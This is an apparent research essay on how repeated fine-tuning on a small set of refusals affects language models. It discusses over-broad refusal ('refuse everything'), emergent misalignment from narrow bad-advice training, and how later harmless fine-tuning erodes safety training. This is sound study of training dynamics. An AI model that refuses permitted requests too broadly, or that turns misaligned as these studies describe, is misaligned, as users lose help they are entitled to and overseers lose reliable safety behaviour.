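| Copies with a sentence from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Copies with a sentence from the bad-advice set | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Plain copies of the original examples did not help, as the two-part objective predicts, because those examples did not contradict the shortcut. Adding one sentence to the same examples made them contradict it and removed most of the effect. The models had still learned a narrower rule just as thoroughly, since they gave bad advice at least 92 percent of the time when asked for advice in the domain they had trained on.

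If the same holds for refusals, a developer should add harmless requests about poisons and weapons before adding more refusals or more poems. This is an inference from one model, fine-tuned for one epoch on a different kind of data. Measurements of emergent misalignment are also sensitive to how the test is set up. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traced much of the disagreement between studies on whether mixing in harmless data prevents it to the length of the test prompts.

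### What repetition adds

In the refusal example so far, the rules fitted the refusals perfectly, but real refusals vary in ways that no rule about harm can predict. Suppose 50 of them open with either "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", for no discernible reason. A learner using the rule needs one extra bit to record each opening, or 50 bits in all. Storing the 50 openings in a list instead would take 10 bits each, or 500 bits.

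After one epoch, the list saves 50 bits but takes 500 to store, so it isn't worth storing. If every epoch counts as fresh evidence, the list saves 50n bits after n epochs and is worth storing once n exceeds 10.

New examples would not have this effect. Ten times as many refusals would contain about 500 such openings, and a list of them would save 500 bits but take 5,000 to store. Repetition increases the saving without making the list longer. In effect, ten showings of one accidental wording count as ten independent observations.

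This argument has a formal version in statistics. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, consider a learner that weighs every possible setting of a network's weights by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the data. A number called the temperature sets how strongly the learner favours the best settings. Lowering it from 1 to 1/10 amounts to counting every example ten times, although it also strengthens the learner's prior preferences, which plain repetition does not. In theory, counting evidence too many times is a mistake, and Wenzel and colleagues warn that lowering the temperature gives individual settings too much weight. Yet in their tests on images and film reviews, temperatures well below 1 gave better predictions on new examples, so overcounting needn't harm performance on data of the same kind.

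Each epoch also may not count as fresh evidence. Wenzel and colleagues write the usual training objective as the average loss over the examples plus a penalty on the weights. Copying the whole dataset ten times does not change the average, so the best weights stay the same. Repetition shifts the model towards the list only if the preference for short rules comes from something that does not grow with training. That preference might come from the weights that fine-tuning starts from, because each further epoch can move the model further from them.

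### Experiments on rules and lookup

Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, do move from applying a general rule to relying on memorized examples during long training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained them on several tasks, including one about urns. Each urn held its own mixture of coloured balls, and the model had to predict the next ball from those already drawn. It could memorize the training urns and work out which one it was seeing, or it could use only the colours drawn so far, which also works for a new urn. With a moderate number of urns, the models first learned the general method and later switched to memorization.

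Wurgaft and colleagues describe the balance with the formula

η = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK,

where η is positive when memorization has the upper hand, N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorization predicts the training data, and ΔK is how much more complicated it is. They fitted γ, α and a third number that sets how heavily complexity counts. In each of three kinds of task, the balance they calculated had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the models' actual behaviour.

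The exponent means that evidence builds up more slowly than training time. If α were 0.5, ten epochs would count as only about three, and the model would need more than 100 epochs, instead of more than ten, to favor the list of openings in the example above. The time to memorization also rose faster than the number of urns. The formula implies that the model may never switch to memorization if memorization predicts the data hardly any better than the general rule does. Unlike fine-tuning on repeated examples, this training used new sequences drawn from the same urns.

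Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, found a case in which training on a small set destroyed a general skill. They taught small transformers to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Training penalized large weights. Memorizing more sums took larger weights, while the general method needed weights of the same size however many sums there were. The researchers concluded that memorizing takes smaller weights than the general method only when the number of sums is below some critical point.

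They tested this by taking networks that could add perfectly and continuing to train them on a subset of the same sums. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to almost zero, even though nothing in the training contradicted what the networks had learned. Above that size, a network trained repeatedly on the same examples first memorizes them and much later learns to add, an effect known as grokking.

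Here a small repeated set did crowd out an ability, but the result is weak evidence about ten epochs of fine-tuning. Each network had one layer and one skill, and the researchers trained it until it stopped changing. Some of their other runs took millions of epochs. Varma and colleagues expect a language model to contain many mechanisms that contribute different things, such as spelling and grammar, with no clear division between a general method and a memorized one.

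In description-length terms, repetition favours lookup when the rule leaves something unexplained or when the examples are few enough to store in little space. Narrow data favours a broad rule. Both can happen in the same set of refusals. Once a model has learned the rule "refuse everything", further epochs have no decisions to correct, but the model can still memorize the wording, which the rule doesn't explain. After ten epochs, it might refuse too widely and use phrases copied from the training set. More epochs could strengthen a broad rule that the model had only half learned after the first, but the rule would be too broad because the data lacked harmless examples.

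### How pretraining changes the cost of a rule

The 60-bit estimate for "refuse when harmful" applies only if the model already has a concept of harm. If it had to learn one from the refusals, the rule would be far longer. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to specify complicated rules this way, so a model can learn them from smaller datasets.

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had measured such an effect in RoBERTa, an early language model. They fine-tuned it to sort sentences into two classes, using examples that fitted two rules at once. For instance, every sentence in one class might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the". They then tested the model on new sentences with only one of these features to see which rule it had learned. They compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on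 between 1 million and about 30 billion words.

Most versions of the model could recognize the grammatical features when only those features fit the examples. When surface features such as capital letters also fit, the versions with up to a billion words of pretraining mostly used those instead. Only the version with 30 billion words often used grammar, and even it used surface features much of the time. So a model can have the concept a developer intends and still learn a cruder rule.

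Warstadt and colleagues then added a few examples that fitted only the grammatical rule. The version pretrained on a billion words typically switched to that rule when such examples made up 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the fine-tuning set. Versions with 10 million or 100 million words needed 0.3 to 1 percent, and the version with a million never fully switched. In one task, the 30-billion-word version needed only 10 such examples in 10,000. All runs lasted five epochs, so the experiment varied which examples were in the set, not how many times the model saw each one.

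How hard a feature is to extract can also depend on small details. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) measured this difficulty in bits for GPT-2, another early model. In tasks about the sentiment of a text, the misleading feature took anywhere from a fifth to more than five times as many bits to extract as the intended one. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs, tended towards the feature that was easier to extract.

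More pretraining doesn't always make the broad rule safer. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model from different points in its pretraining on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned on other questions and some became slightly safer, and the direction changed back and forth as pretraining went on. The paper conjectures that the internal features linking insecure code with broader bad behaviour can suddenly break down or recover. If so, two versions of one model could learn different rules from the same 1,000 refusals.

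For a given starting model, the broad rule may be hard to avoid. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run to look for a solution that fitted the data equally well but did less damage elsewhere, and found no convincing one. However, the model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped to predict its behaviour afterwards.

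### Does training find the shortest rule?

An obvious objection is that fine-tuning lowers the loss, and the loss includes no penalty for rules that take longer to describe.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, show that training can miss a far shorter solution even when the objective rewards short descriptions. Their task was to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They set a transformer's weights by hand to solve it with a rule of about 870 bits, and it was right on every training string and all the longer strings they tested. They then trained the same kind of network from random weights, with an objective that penalized description length. The trained network was also right on every training string, but its description took 2.8 million bits, and it was right on only 60 percent of the longer strings, where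 guessing would get about 50 percent.

This rules out a literal reading of the second view, in which training always finds the shortest rule, but not a weaker reading. Counting 1s is known to be hard for transformers to learn, whereas a model that can already refuse may need only a small change to refuse more often. *STAR-1*'s five-epoch runs adjusted the model only about 40 times, which left little time to learn a complicated rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* also cites earlier results in which gradient descent, the step-by-step method used in training, tended to find the less complex solutions among those that fitted the data.

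The measure that Marty and colleagues use fits this weaker reading, because it defines a short rule as one that a network learns quickly. The definition avoids circularity because they measured how quickly networks learn each feature separately, then predicted what other networks would do with all the features present, and that prediction could have failed. For a language model, the corresponding measure is how many examples it needs, starting from its pretrained weights, to learn "refuse everything" compared with "refuse when harmful".

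This preference comes from the starting weights. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) distinguishes between a preference built into the training objective, which affects every adjustment, and a favourable starting point, which only determines where the search begins. Pretraining gives a model a favourable starting point, so fine-tuning with enough repetition could move the model away from the rules that pretraining had made easy to learn, as happened with the urns.

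The easiest rule to learn may also have nothing to do with harm or values. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a handful of good examples could almost instantly undo narrow bad training, but most of that recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the lengths matched, the quick recovery disappeared, and the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Refusals tend to be much shorter than ordinary answers, so a model trained on two-sentence refusals could learn to keep every reply short.

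## The third view: the small safety set is what gets lost

The third view is that training on refusals affects a model too weakly, whereas the first two hold that it affects the model too strongly. A developer might pretrain a model on a trillion tokens and then add ten million tokens of safety data, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. If the model's behaviour reflects all its training data in proportion to size, the safety data has very little effect, and later fine-tuning on something else will erase that effect before it changes anything more general. Repeating the safety examples would then help by giving them more weight.

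Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) expressed this view mathematically in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They use "alignment" to mean training that makes a model helpful, truthful or safe, and "elasticity" to mean a model's tendency to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. The paper won a Best Paper award at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing.

### One code for several datasets

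The theory treats a model as a compressor that must use a single code for everything it was trained on. For simplicity, Ji and colleagues write every text as a string of 0s and 1s and arrange the strings in a token tree. The tree branches to 0 or 1 at each step, so each text is a path from the root to an end marker. An end marker's weight is the share of texts that finish there, and a branching point's weight is the sum of the weights of the end markers below it.

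In the theory, a model of limited size can't represent the whole tree, so it keeps only the top d layers and encodes longer texts in pieces. Larger models keep more layers. The model then uses Huffman coding, a standard method that gives common strings shorter codes than rare ones.

To compress several datasets together, the model merges their trees. Each weight in the merged tree is the average of the weights in the separate trees, with larger datasets counting for more. In this invented example, the pretraining data contains four strings, and every safety example is the string 11.

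| String | Share of pretraining data | Share of safety data | Code length if pretraining data is 99 times larger | Code length if the two are equal in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 01 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| 10 | 1/8 | 0 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 11 | 1/8 | 1 | 3 bits | 1 bit |

When the pretraining data is 99 times larger than the safety data, the code is the same as it would be with no safety data. Each safety example takes 3 bits, while a pretraining string takes 1.75 on average. When the two datasets are the same size, a safety example takes 1 bit, and the average for pretraining strings rises to 2.25.

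The compression rate is the length of the encoded data divided by its original length, so a lower rate means better compression. Ji and colleagues normalize it by subtracting log M, where M is the number of endpoints in the dataset's pruned tree, to make datasets with different numbers of possible strings easier to compare. The theorem is about changes in the rate, which the subtraction doesn't affect.

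### Why the smaller dataset loses more

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model again, on a dataset much smaller than the safety set. Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety set. According to the theorem, the normalized rates then change in the proportion

Δγ(safety) ≈ −k · Δγ(pretraining),

up to a constant factor. The model gets worse at compressing the safety set and slightly better at compressing the pretraining data.

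The paper's proof is long, but the ratio follows from a general fact about minimums. The merged code minimizes the total number of bits for the two datasets, and near a minimum, a small change to the code hardly changes the total. So if a small change saves a million bits on the pretraining data, it must add about a million on the safety set. Over a trillion pretraining tokens, that is a millionth of a bit per token. Over ten million safety tokens, it is a tenth of a bit per token, 100,000 times as much.

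Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with a dataset's size corresponding to a spring's stiffness. The same force stretches both springs, but the weaker one stretches further. They also compare the model to a planner who divides resources between a metropolis and some villages and serves the metropolis first. This is close to the allocation argument behind the first view, but here the villages correspond to the safety data.

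If the same reasoning applied to the refusal training itself, ten million tokens of refusals could hardly disturb what a model had learned from a trillion tokens. The model would keep its general abilities, and the developer's problem would be making the refusals last.

### The experiments on resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested for two effects. The first, which they call resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretrained behaviour is harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, for one epoch on each of three datasets, covering general instructions, truthfulness and safety. They saved a copy of the model after each third of the epoch and collected each copy's answers to new prompts. Then they trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and vice versa.

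Going backwards gave a lower training loss than going forwards in all 27 comparisons. On the safety data, the loss was 0.3 to 17 percent lower.

This result has a simpler explanation than a pull from pretraining. A later copy has already trained on everything the earlier copy did, while the earlier copy has not trained on the later examples, so training the later copy to imitate the earlier one should be easier than the reverse. Even the earliest copy had already been through a third of the fine-tuning, so the experiment did not test a return all the way to the pretrained model.

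The second effect is rebound, in which models given more alignment training lose the trained behaviour faster when they are later trained in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Google's Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of either safe answers or positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of examples of the opposite kind. The models that had received more of the first kind started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then slowed, which they attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour.

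They found the same pattern with four other training methods, including reinforcement learning. The pattern was stronger in the larger Qwen models, which they tested at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also stronger in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, that had more pretraining.

Opposing examples would lower a model's score whether or not pretraining exerted any pull, so the fall alone is weak evidence for the theory. The speed of the fall and the later levelling off are better evidence. Ji and colleagues also ran the film-review experiment in reverse, with negative reviews first and positive ones second, and the models rebounded again. The effect therefore isn't limited to good behaviour, and a small set of bad examples should be just as easy to lose.

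### Does the theory describe fine-tuning?

Ji and colleagues say the theory's main limitation is its assumption that the weights in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items have most of the total. They call for measurements of the real distribution. But the ratio of k to 1 does not depend on this assumption, because the argument about minimums works for any distribution.

The assumptions about which datasets resemble each other matter more, because they determine which dataset loses. In the version of the theorem on Peking University's project page, the pretraining data has three equal parts. The theorem assumes that the safety set has the same distribution as the second part and that the later fine-tuning data has the same distribution as the third. If the later data consisted of more refusals instead, the same calculation would show the safety set gaining and the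 pretraining data losing. It is also hard to believe that refusals of harmful requests resemble a third of a pretraining corpus.

The result changed direction between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, the three datasets were independent and both normalized rates rose with later training. In the current version, the rate on pretraining data falls, as the argument about minimums requires.

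A more basic problem is that the theory leaves out the order of training. A merged tree is the same whichever dataset came first. Fine-tuning on refusals alone includes no pretraining text, so pretraining affects the outcome only through the weights it left behind. Those weights might make the old behaviour easy to recover, but a trillion pretraining tokens do not outweigh ten million refusal tokens when the model is training only on the refusals.

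The examples in *STAR-1* were a tiny fraction of everything the models had trained on, yet they made the models much safer. In a joint code weighted by size, such a small set should have had almost no effect, much as the models in the first view's mixing experiments failed to learn biographies below a threshold share.

A defender of the theory could reply that most pretraining text does not compete with refusals, because recipes and football reports lie on other branches of the tree. Few web pages begin with a user asking a chatbot for a poison, so the safety set might be the majority on that branch. This would explain why a small set works, but the relevant k would then be the ratio on the branches where the two kinds of data disagree, which nobody knows, rather than 100,000 to 1. Where they don't disagree, a model that can distinguish the contexts can fit both.

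### Later evidence on what wears safety training away

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction they derived from elasticity in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They expected harmless examples with large gradients, which call for large changes to the weights, to push a model back towards its pretrained behaviour more than other harmless examples would. They selected sets of 3,000 examples from 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers and fine-tuned two models on each set for three epochs.

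They then measured how many harmful requests succeeded. They also measured a safety margin, which is a model's average distance from complete safety failure under random changes to its weights.

| Examples used | Margin kept, Qwen-2.5-7B | Margin kept, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests that succeeded, Qwen | Harmful requests that succeeded, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
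| Largest gradients | 62% | 72% | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 73% | 78% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Middling gradients | 83% | 88% | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The large-gradient examples left the models closest to their pretrained versions and furthest from the safety-trained ones. This supports the idea that later training can undo alignment by moving a model back toward its pretrained version. But the difference was sometimes slight. Measured by how far apart the models' predicted probabilities were, Qwen ended up 0.14 from its pretrained version after the large-gradient examples and 0.15 after the random ones.

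The sets all contained the same number of examples, so dataset size cannot explain why one did so much more damage than another. Bach and colleagues found that the large-gradient examples were mostly classification tasks and factual questions with very short answers. The safety-trained models tended to answer at length, and these examples trained them to answer briefly. Part of the damage may therefore come from this difference in format. *An Emergent Mirage* similarly found that response length accounted for much of an apparent recovery from bad training.

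Bach and colleagues also checked whether the examples' gradients pointed from the safety-trained weights back towards the pretrained ones. In parts of the final layer, larger gradients pointed somewhat more in that direction, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41. They found no such relationship in the middle layers, and they call the analysis preliminary.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a rival explanation: where safety training is located in the model matters more than the amount of data. It reports that refusals depend on a concentrated structure near the model's output, where small changes to the weights have large effects. Fine-tuning on as few as 100 random harmless examples could displace this structure, while reducing the model's usefulness much less than its safety. Ji and colleagues' theorem also predicts that general ability will suffer less than safety, so this result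 does not distinguish between the two explanations.

The two explanations imply different remedies. If the safety set is lost because it is small, more safety data should help. If refusals are fragile because they depend on a few sensitive weights, the developer needs to make them depend on more of the network, and extra copies of the same examples might not do that. *When Safety Routing Breaks* mainly examined models aligned by fine-tuning on demonstrations or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and it leaves open whether the largest models are fragile in the same way.

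### Would repetition protect the safety set?

In the merged tree, ten copies of a dataset count exactly as much as a dataset ten times as large with the same proportions. Ten epochs on the ten-million-token safety set would therefore reduce k from 100,000 to 10,000. The safety set would then lose a tenth as much for the same gain on the pretraining data, but the two sets would have equal weight only after 100,000 epochs.

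Repeating examples works less well than adding new ones, though, because repetition also reinforces incidental wording, such as the refusal openings described under the second view, and each further epoch has less loss left to reduce.

The TinyLlama results are indirect evidence on this question. Ji and colleagues compared versions trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens and treated these as increasing amounts of pretraining data. But TinyLlama's developers reached 3 trillion tokens by training about three times on the same roughly 1 trillion. If the later versions rebounded more strongly because the pretraining data had more influence on them, then repeated passes contributed to that influence. However, this is one small model, and the repeated data was a large and varied corpus, very unlike 1,000 refusals.

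Another result from Ji and colleagues counts against repetition as a remedy. They measured how much unsafe data it took to return a safety-trained model's predicted probabilities almost to those of the pretrained model. Llama2-7B needed 24 percent less unsafe data after training on 10,000 safe examples than after 1,000, and Gemma-2B needed 35 percent less, although the larger safety set had moved both models further from their pretrained versions. On the spring analogy, the larger set should have been stiffer and harder to shift.

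One possible reason is that a model with more safety training has learned the difference between safe and unsafe answers more sharply, as a single general rule, so a few opposing examples can reverse the whole rule. The experiment did not test this. It also increased safety training by adding distinct examples rather than repeating the same ones, so a set of 1,000 refusals shown ten times could be easier or harder to undo.

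## The fourth view: repetition is mostly harmless and often helps

The fourth view treats repetition as ordinary good practice, whereas the third treats it as a possible remedy for a dataset that is too small. Its reasoning is that good examples are expensive to write and a model rarely learns everything in them from one pass. Developers already repeat fine-tuning data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) lists two epochs of fine-tuning for the open model Olmo 3, two or three for DeepSeek-R1, and 15 for LIMO, a model trained on a small set of worked solutions.

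### Fewer examples, shown more often

Kopiczko and colleagues asked how best to use a fixed amount of training. They used batches of one example, so the number of weight updates equaled the number of examples times the number of epochs. A run of 51,200 updates could be one epoch on 51,200 examples or 128 epochs on 400. They tried sets of 200 to 51,200 examples, each contained in the next larger set, and trained for up to 256 epochs.

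The examples were reasoning traces of up to 10,000 tokens each, covering mathematics, coding, following instructions and general conversation. The researchers trained three base models, which had been pretrained but not instruction-trained, and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table shows the average score over the three tests after 51,200 adjustments.

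| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9% | 34.4% | 18.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B averaged 39 percent after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, compared with 17 percent after one epoch on 51,200. The researchers used the learning rate that worked best for each model in single-epoch training, which, if anything, favoured the larger set.

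The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 29.1 percent at 8 epochs to 12.4 percent at 128, which was still better than its score after one epoch. Its training set also shrank from 6,400 examples to 400 between those two runs, so the fall may come from the extra repetition or from having less varied data.

A developer with only 1,000 refusals can't use 51,200 others instead, so they must choose whether to show the same set once or ten times. Another experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues comes closer to this choice. They trained Olmo3-7B on mathematical solutions written by Qwen3-8B, with budgets of 6,400 and 25,600 adjustments. Some sets were used with both budgets, and the larger budget gave them four times as many epochs.

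| Examples | Score in the shorter run | Score in the longer run |
|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 10.6% (1 epoch) | 24.1% (4 epochs) |
| 3,200 | 17.3% (2 epochs) | 33.3% (8 epochs) |
| 1,600 | 22.1% (4 epochs) | 35.5% (16 epochs) |
| 800 | 25.4% (8 epochs) | 30.1% (32 epochs) |

With the set held fixed, more epochs helped every time, though much less for the set the model had already seen eight times. But on four business tasks, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found that the judged quality of the answers did not improve beyond about two epochs.

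### Much of the gain was learning to finish

Olmo3-7B often failed to reach the end of an answer. The test cut off each attempt at 30,000 tokens, and an attempt without a final answer counted as wrong. After one epoch, the model finished only 24 percent of its attempts, compared with 89 percent after 32. For GPQA, Kopiczko and colleagues separated finishing from being right. (The overall scores in this breakdown are somewhat higher than the GPQA scores in their main results.)

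| Epochs | Examples | Attempts finished | Correct, of all attempts | Correct, of finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

Accuracy among finished attempts hardly changed, so nearly all the gain on this test came with finishing more attempts. Reasoning could still have improved without it showing in the last column. If the one-epoch model finished mainly the easier questions, 41 percent accuracy on almost all the questions is better than 43 percent on the easy third.

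The model trained on 51,200 endings in every run of the comparison, so more practice at ending an answer can't explain the difference. Seeing the same endings again somehow mattered, and Kopiczko and colleagues leave the cause as an open problem. They suggest that the extra epochs may draw out abilities the model already had from pretraining. A further experiment fits that suggestion, because the benefit of repetition did not depend on the answers being correct. They split Qwen3-8B's solutions into those with right and wrong final answers and trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on each kind. The model trained on wrong solutions scored 29 percent on GPQA and 40 percent on AIME 2024, while the one trained on right solutions scored 23 and 37 percent.

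In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose a cause for a similar effect in small networks. In one task, a two-layer network had to work out which 6 of 20 binary inputs determine the answer. It learned this in 1,500 steps when it trained repeatedly on about 16,000 of the roughly one million possible input combinations, but needed more than 2,000 steps when it trained on all of them. Liu and colleagues argue that a small sample is lopsided by chance, which makes some layers grow faster than others and so speeds up learning. Even a small set with random labels gave a similar speedup, and the advantage shrank considerably when they adjusted the starting weights or learning rates of individual layers. Their networks started from random weights, so this explanation may not apply to fine-tuning a pretrained model, whose layers have already grown.

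### How they measured forgetting

To check whether repeated training had damaged other abilities, Kopiczko and colleagues tested Olmo3-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They compared many epochs on 200 examples with a single epoch on larger sets, keeping the number of adjustments to the model equal. Both lowered the score relative to the base model, but repetition lowered it less, possibly because already memorized examples change a model less than new ones do.

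This is good evidence against the idea that heavy repetition necessarily wipes out general knowledge. But the researchers tested the model by showing it five solved examples and then comparing the probabilities it gave to the available options, so it never wrote an answer. A model that had become much quicker to refuse or moralize could get the same score as before.

### Training to near-zero loss on open-ended text

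An earlier experiment repeated examples until the models had almost nothing left to learn from them. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, trained several models for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long. They then had the models continue other texts by always choosing the most probable next token, a method that tends to make language models repeat themselves.

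The training largely eliminated these loops. Human judges compared each continuation with the original text. For longer passages, the share they judged at least as good rose from 26 to 43 percent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 17 to 45 percent for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. Fewer than 2 percent of the models' texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the fiction, so the models were not simply reciting it.

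The same models had become far worse by the usual measure, perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss per token. Llama's perplexity on the openings of the test passages rose from 36 to 389, an increase in loss of about 3.4 bits per token. A model can therefore write better text while becoming much worse at predicting text that people wrote, so a rise in loss alone does not show that repetition has crowded out ability.

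Llama's MMLU score fell from 66.6 to 60.2 percent, and DeepSeek's fell from 49.4 to 48.4. On a set of short language tasks, some scores rose and others fell. Carlsson and colleagues conclude that the models' abilities remained mostly intact, but Llama's accuracy at recognizing duplicate questions, with no examples in the prompt, fell from 59 to 27 percent.

In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 260 epochs on 2,000 samples. In TinyLlama's output, the share of distinct tokens rose from 40 to 68 percent, and that of repeated word pairs fell from 59 to 14 percent. Making the original model equally confident without further training had almost no effect, so the training had changed which tokens the model preferred. But training all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's weights hardly reduced the repeated pairs.

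The experiment also worked with short news items, which Li and colleagues chose because they are formulaic. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to repeat a uniform dataset, but the items still covered many subjects, and the main measures assessed how varied the words were, not coherence or factual accuracy.

These results may be connected to the reasoning experiment, though neither group tested this. A model stuck in a loop never reaches its final answer, so if repeated training breaks loops, it should also help the model finish.

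### Reusing data in pretraining

Most measurements of what a repeated example is worth come from pretraining. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, define the value of repeated tokens as

η = (U′ − U)/(D − U),

where U is the number of different tokens in the dataset, D is the total number shown, and U′ is the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss in one epoch. If η is 1, repeated tokens are as good as new ones. In one of their runs, a model with 1 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 1 billion tokens, and η was 0.59. The 3 billion repeated tokens were worth about 1.8 billion fresh ones.

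In the main experiments, seeing a token a second time was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as seeing a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after about four epochs in short training runs and about ten in long ones. Further repetition could do harm. In the shortest runs, the average value was zero or negative after eight epochs, so training for a single epoch would have been at least as good.

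Better training settings may increase how many times data can usefully be repeated. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that with a well-chosen batch size, repeating 1 billion tokens matched training on 8 to 16 times as much unique data. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that each additional epoch does more harm than the one before, and that the harm grows faster for larger models and smaller datasets.

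Those last two conditions describe fine-tuning on refusals, but the pretraining formulas do not apply to it. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss from repetition, compared with fresh data, depends on z = (R − 1)N/U, where R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters, and U the number of unique tokens. In their main experiments, z reached about 100. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained for ten epochs on 50,000 tokens of refusals, z is 1.4 million. The formula would predict tens of thousands of bits of extra loss per byte of text, although a byte contains only eight bits. Like Hernandez and colleagues' harmful range, the formula describes models trained from scratch.

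The pretraining results also conflict on uniform text. Chai and Xiong found that repetition did more harm when the source was more predictable. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that sources on which a model reaches a lower loss, which are also the more predictable ones, could generally tolerate more repetitions. One difference is that Chai and Xiong trained on each source separately, while the other study repeated one high-quality source as part of a larger mixture.

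Mixing in other text seems to matter a great deal. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, trained a model with 100 million parameters on 800 million tokens of mathematics, adding different amounts of web text to each epoch. When web text made up 6 percent of the mix, the model's score on mathematics problems peaked after about 30 epochs and was far better than with mathematics alone. When web text made up half the mix, the score peaked after about 175 epochs.

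Zuo and colleagues attribute the later peaks to the longer gaps between showings. In a separate test, their model mostly forgot the details of a text after another 1 to 5 billion tokens, and they argue that a text is safe to repeat once the model has begun to forget it. When a model is fine-tuned on 1,000 refusals alone, each refusal returns after only about 50,000 tokens. The model would have no chance to forget it, unless the number of tokens needed for forgetting changes greatly with the size of the model and the kind of training.

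### Repeating a specialist set from the start

If mixing and spacing make repetition safer, a developer could move the small dataset out of fine-tuning and spread it through pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026), from the training-data company DatologyAI, tested this with three specialist sets of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs. The models had 1 billion parameters. Some trained on 200 billion tokens of general text, and others on the same total with a specialist set mixed in, at up to 5 percent of the tokens, or about 33 epochs of that set. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the specialist set, stopping when the loss on held-out specialist text began to rise.

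The models that had seen the specialist data from the start ended with 0.8 to 2.0 percent lower loss on it. They also lost less general knowledge during fine-tuning. Baek and colleagues explain that these models began fine-tuning closer to the target and needed to change less. Models that saw the data only in fine-tuning began to overfit after about five epochs. Yet a model that had already seen the music set 33 times in pretraining overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model seeing it for the first time. Adding 10 or 20 percent general text to the fine-tuning data slowed overfitting but did not close the gap.

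This is the best evidence that even dozens of repetitions can leave general ability unharmed if they are mixed with other text, but it comes from large sets. With 3 million tokens of music, the model overfitted even when the researchers introduced the set late in pretraining, at 1 percent of the mixture. A set of 1,000 refusals is one-sixtieth that size. At 0.1 percent of 200 billion tokens, it would appear 4,000 times. Showing it only 33 times would reduce its share to less than a thousandth of one percent, and on the third view it would then have hardly any effect.

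### What would have to hold for refusals

The reasoning result carries over only if a model still has something useful to learn from the refusals after the first epoch. The reasoning traces were long and varied. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, 1,600 of them would contain 8 million tokens, 160 times as many as the 1,000 refusals. A two-sentence refusal contains little beyond the decision to refuse and the wording, so the model may learn everything useful from the refusals much sooner.

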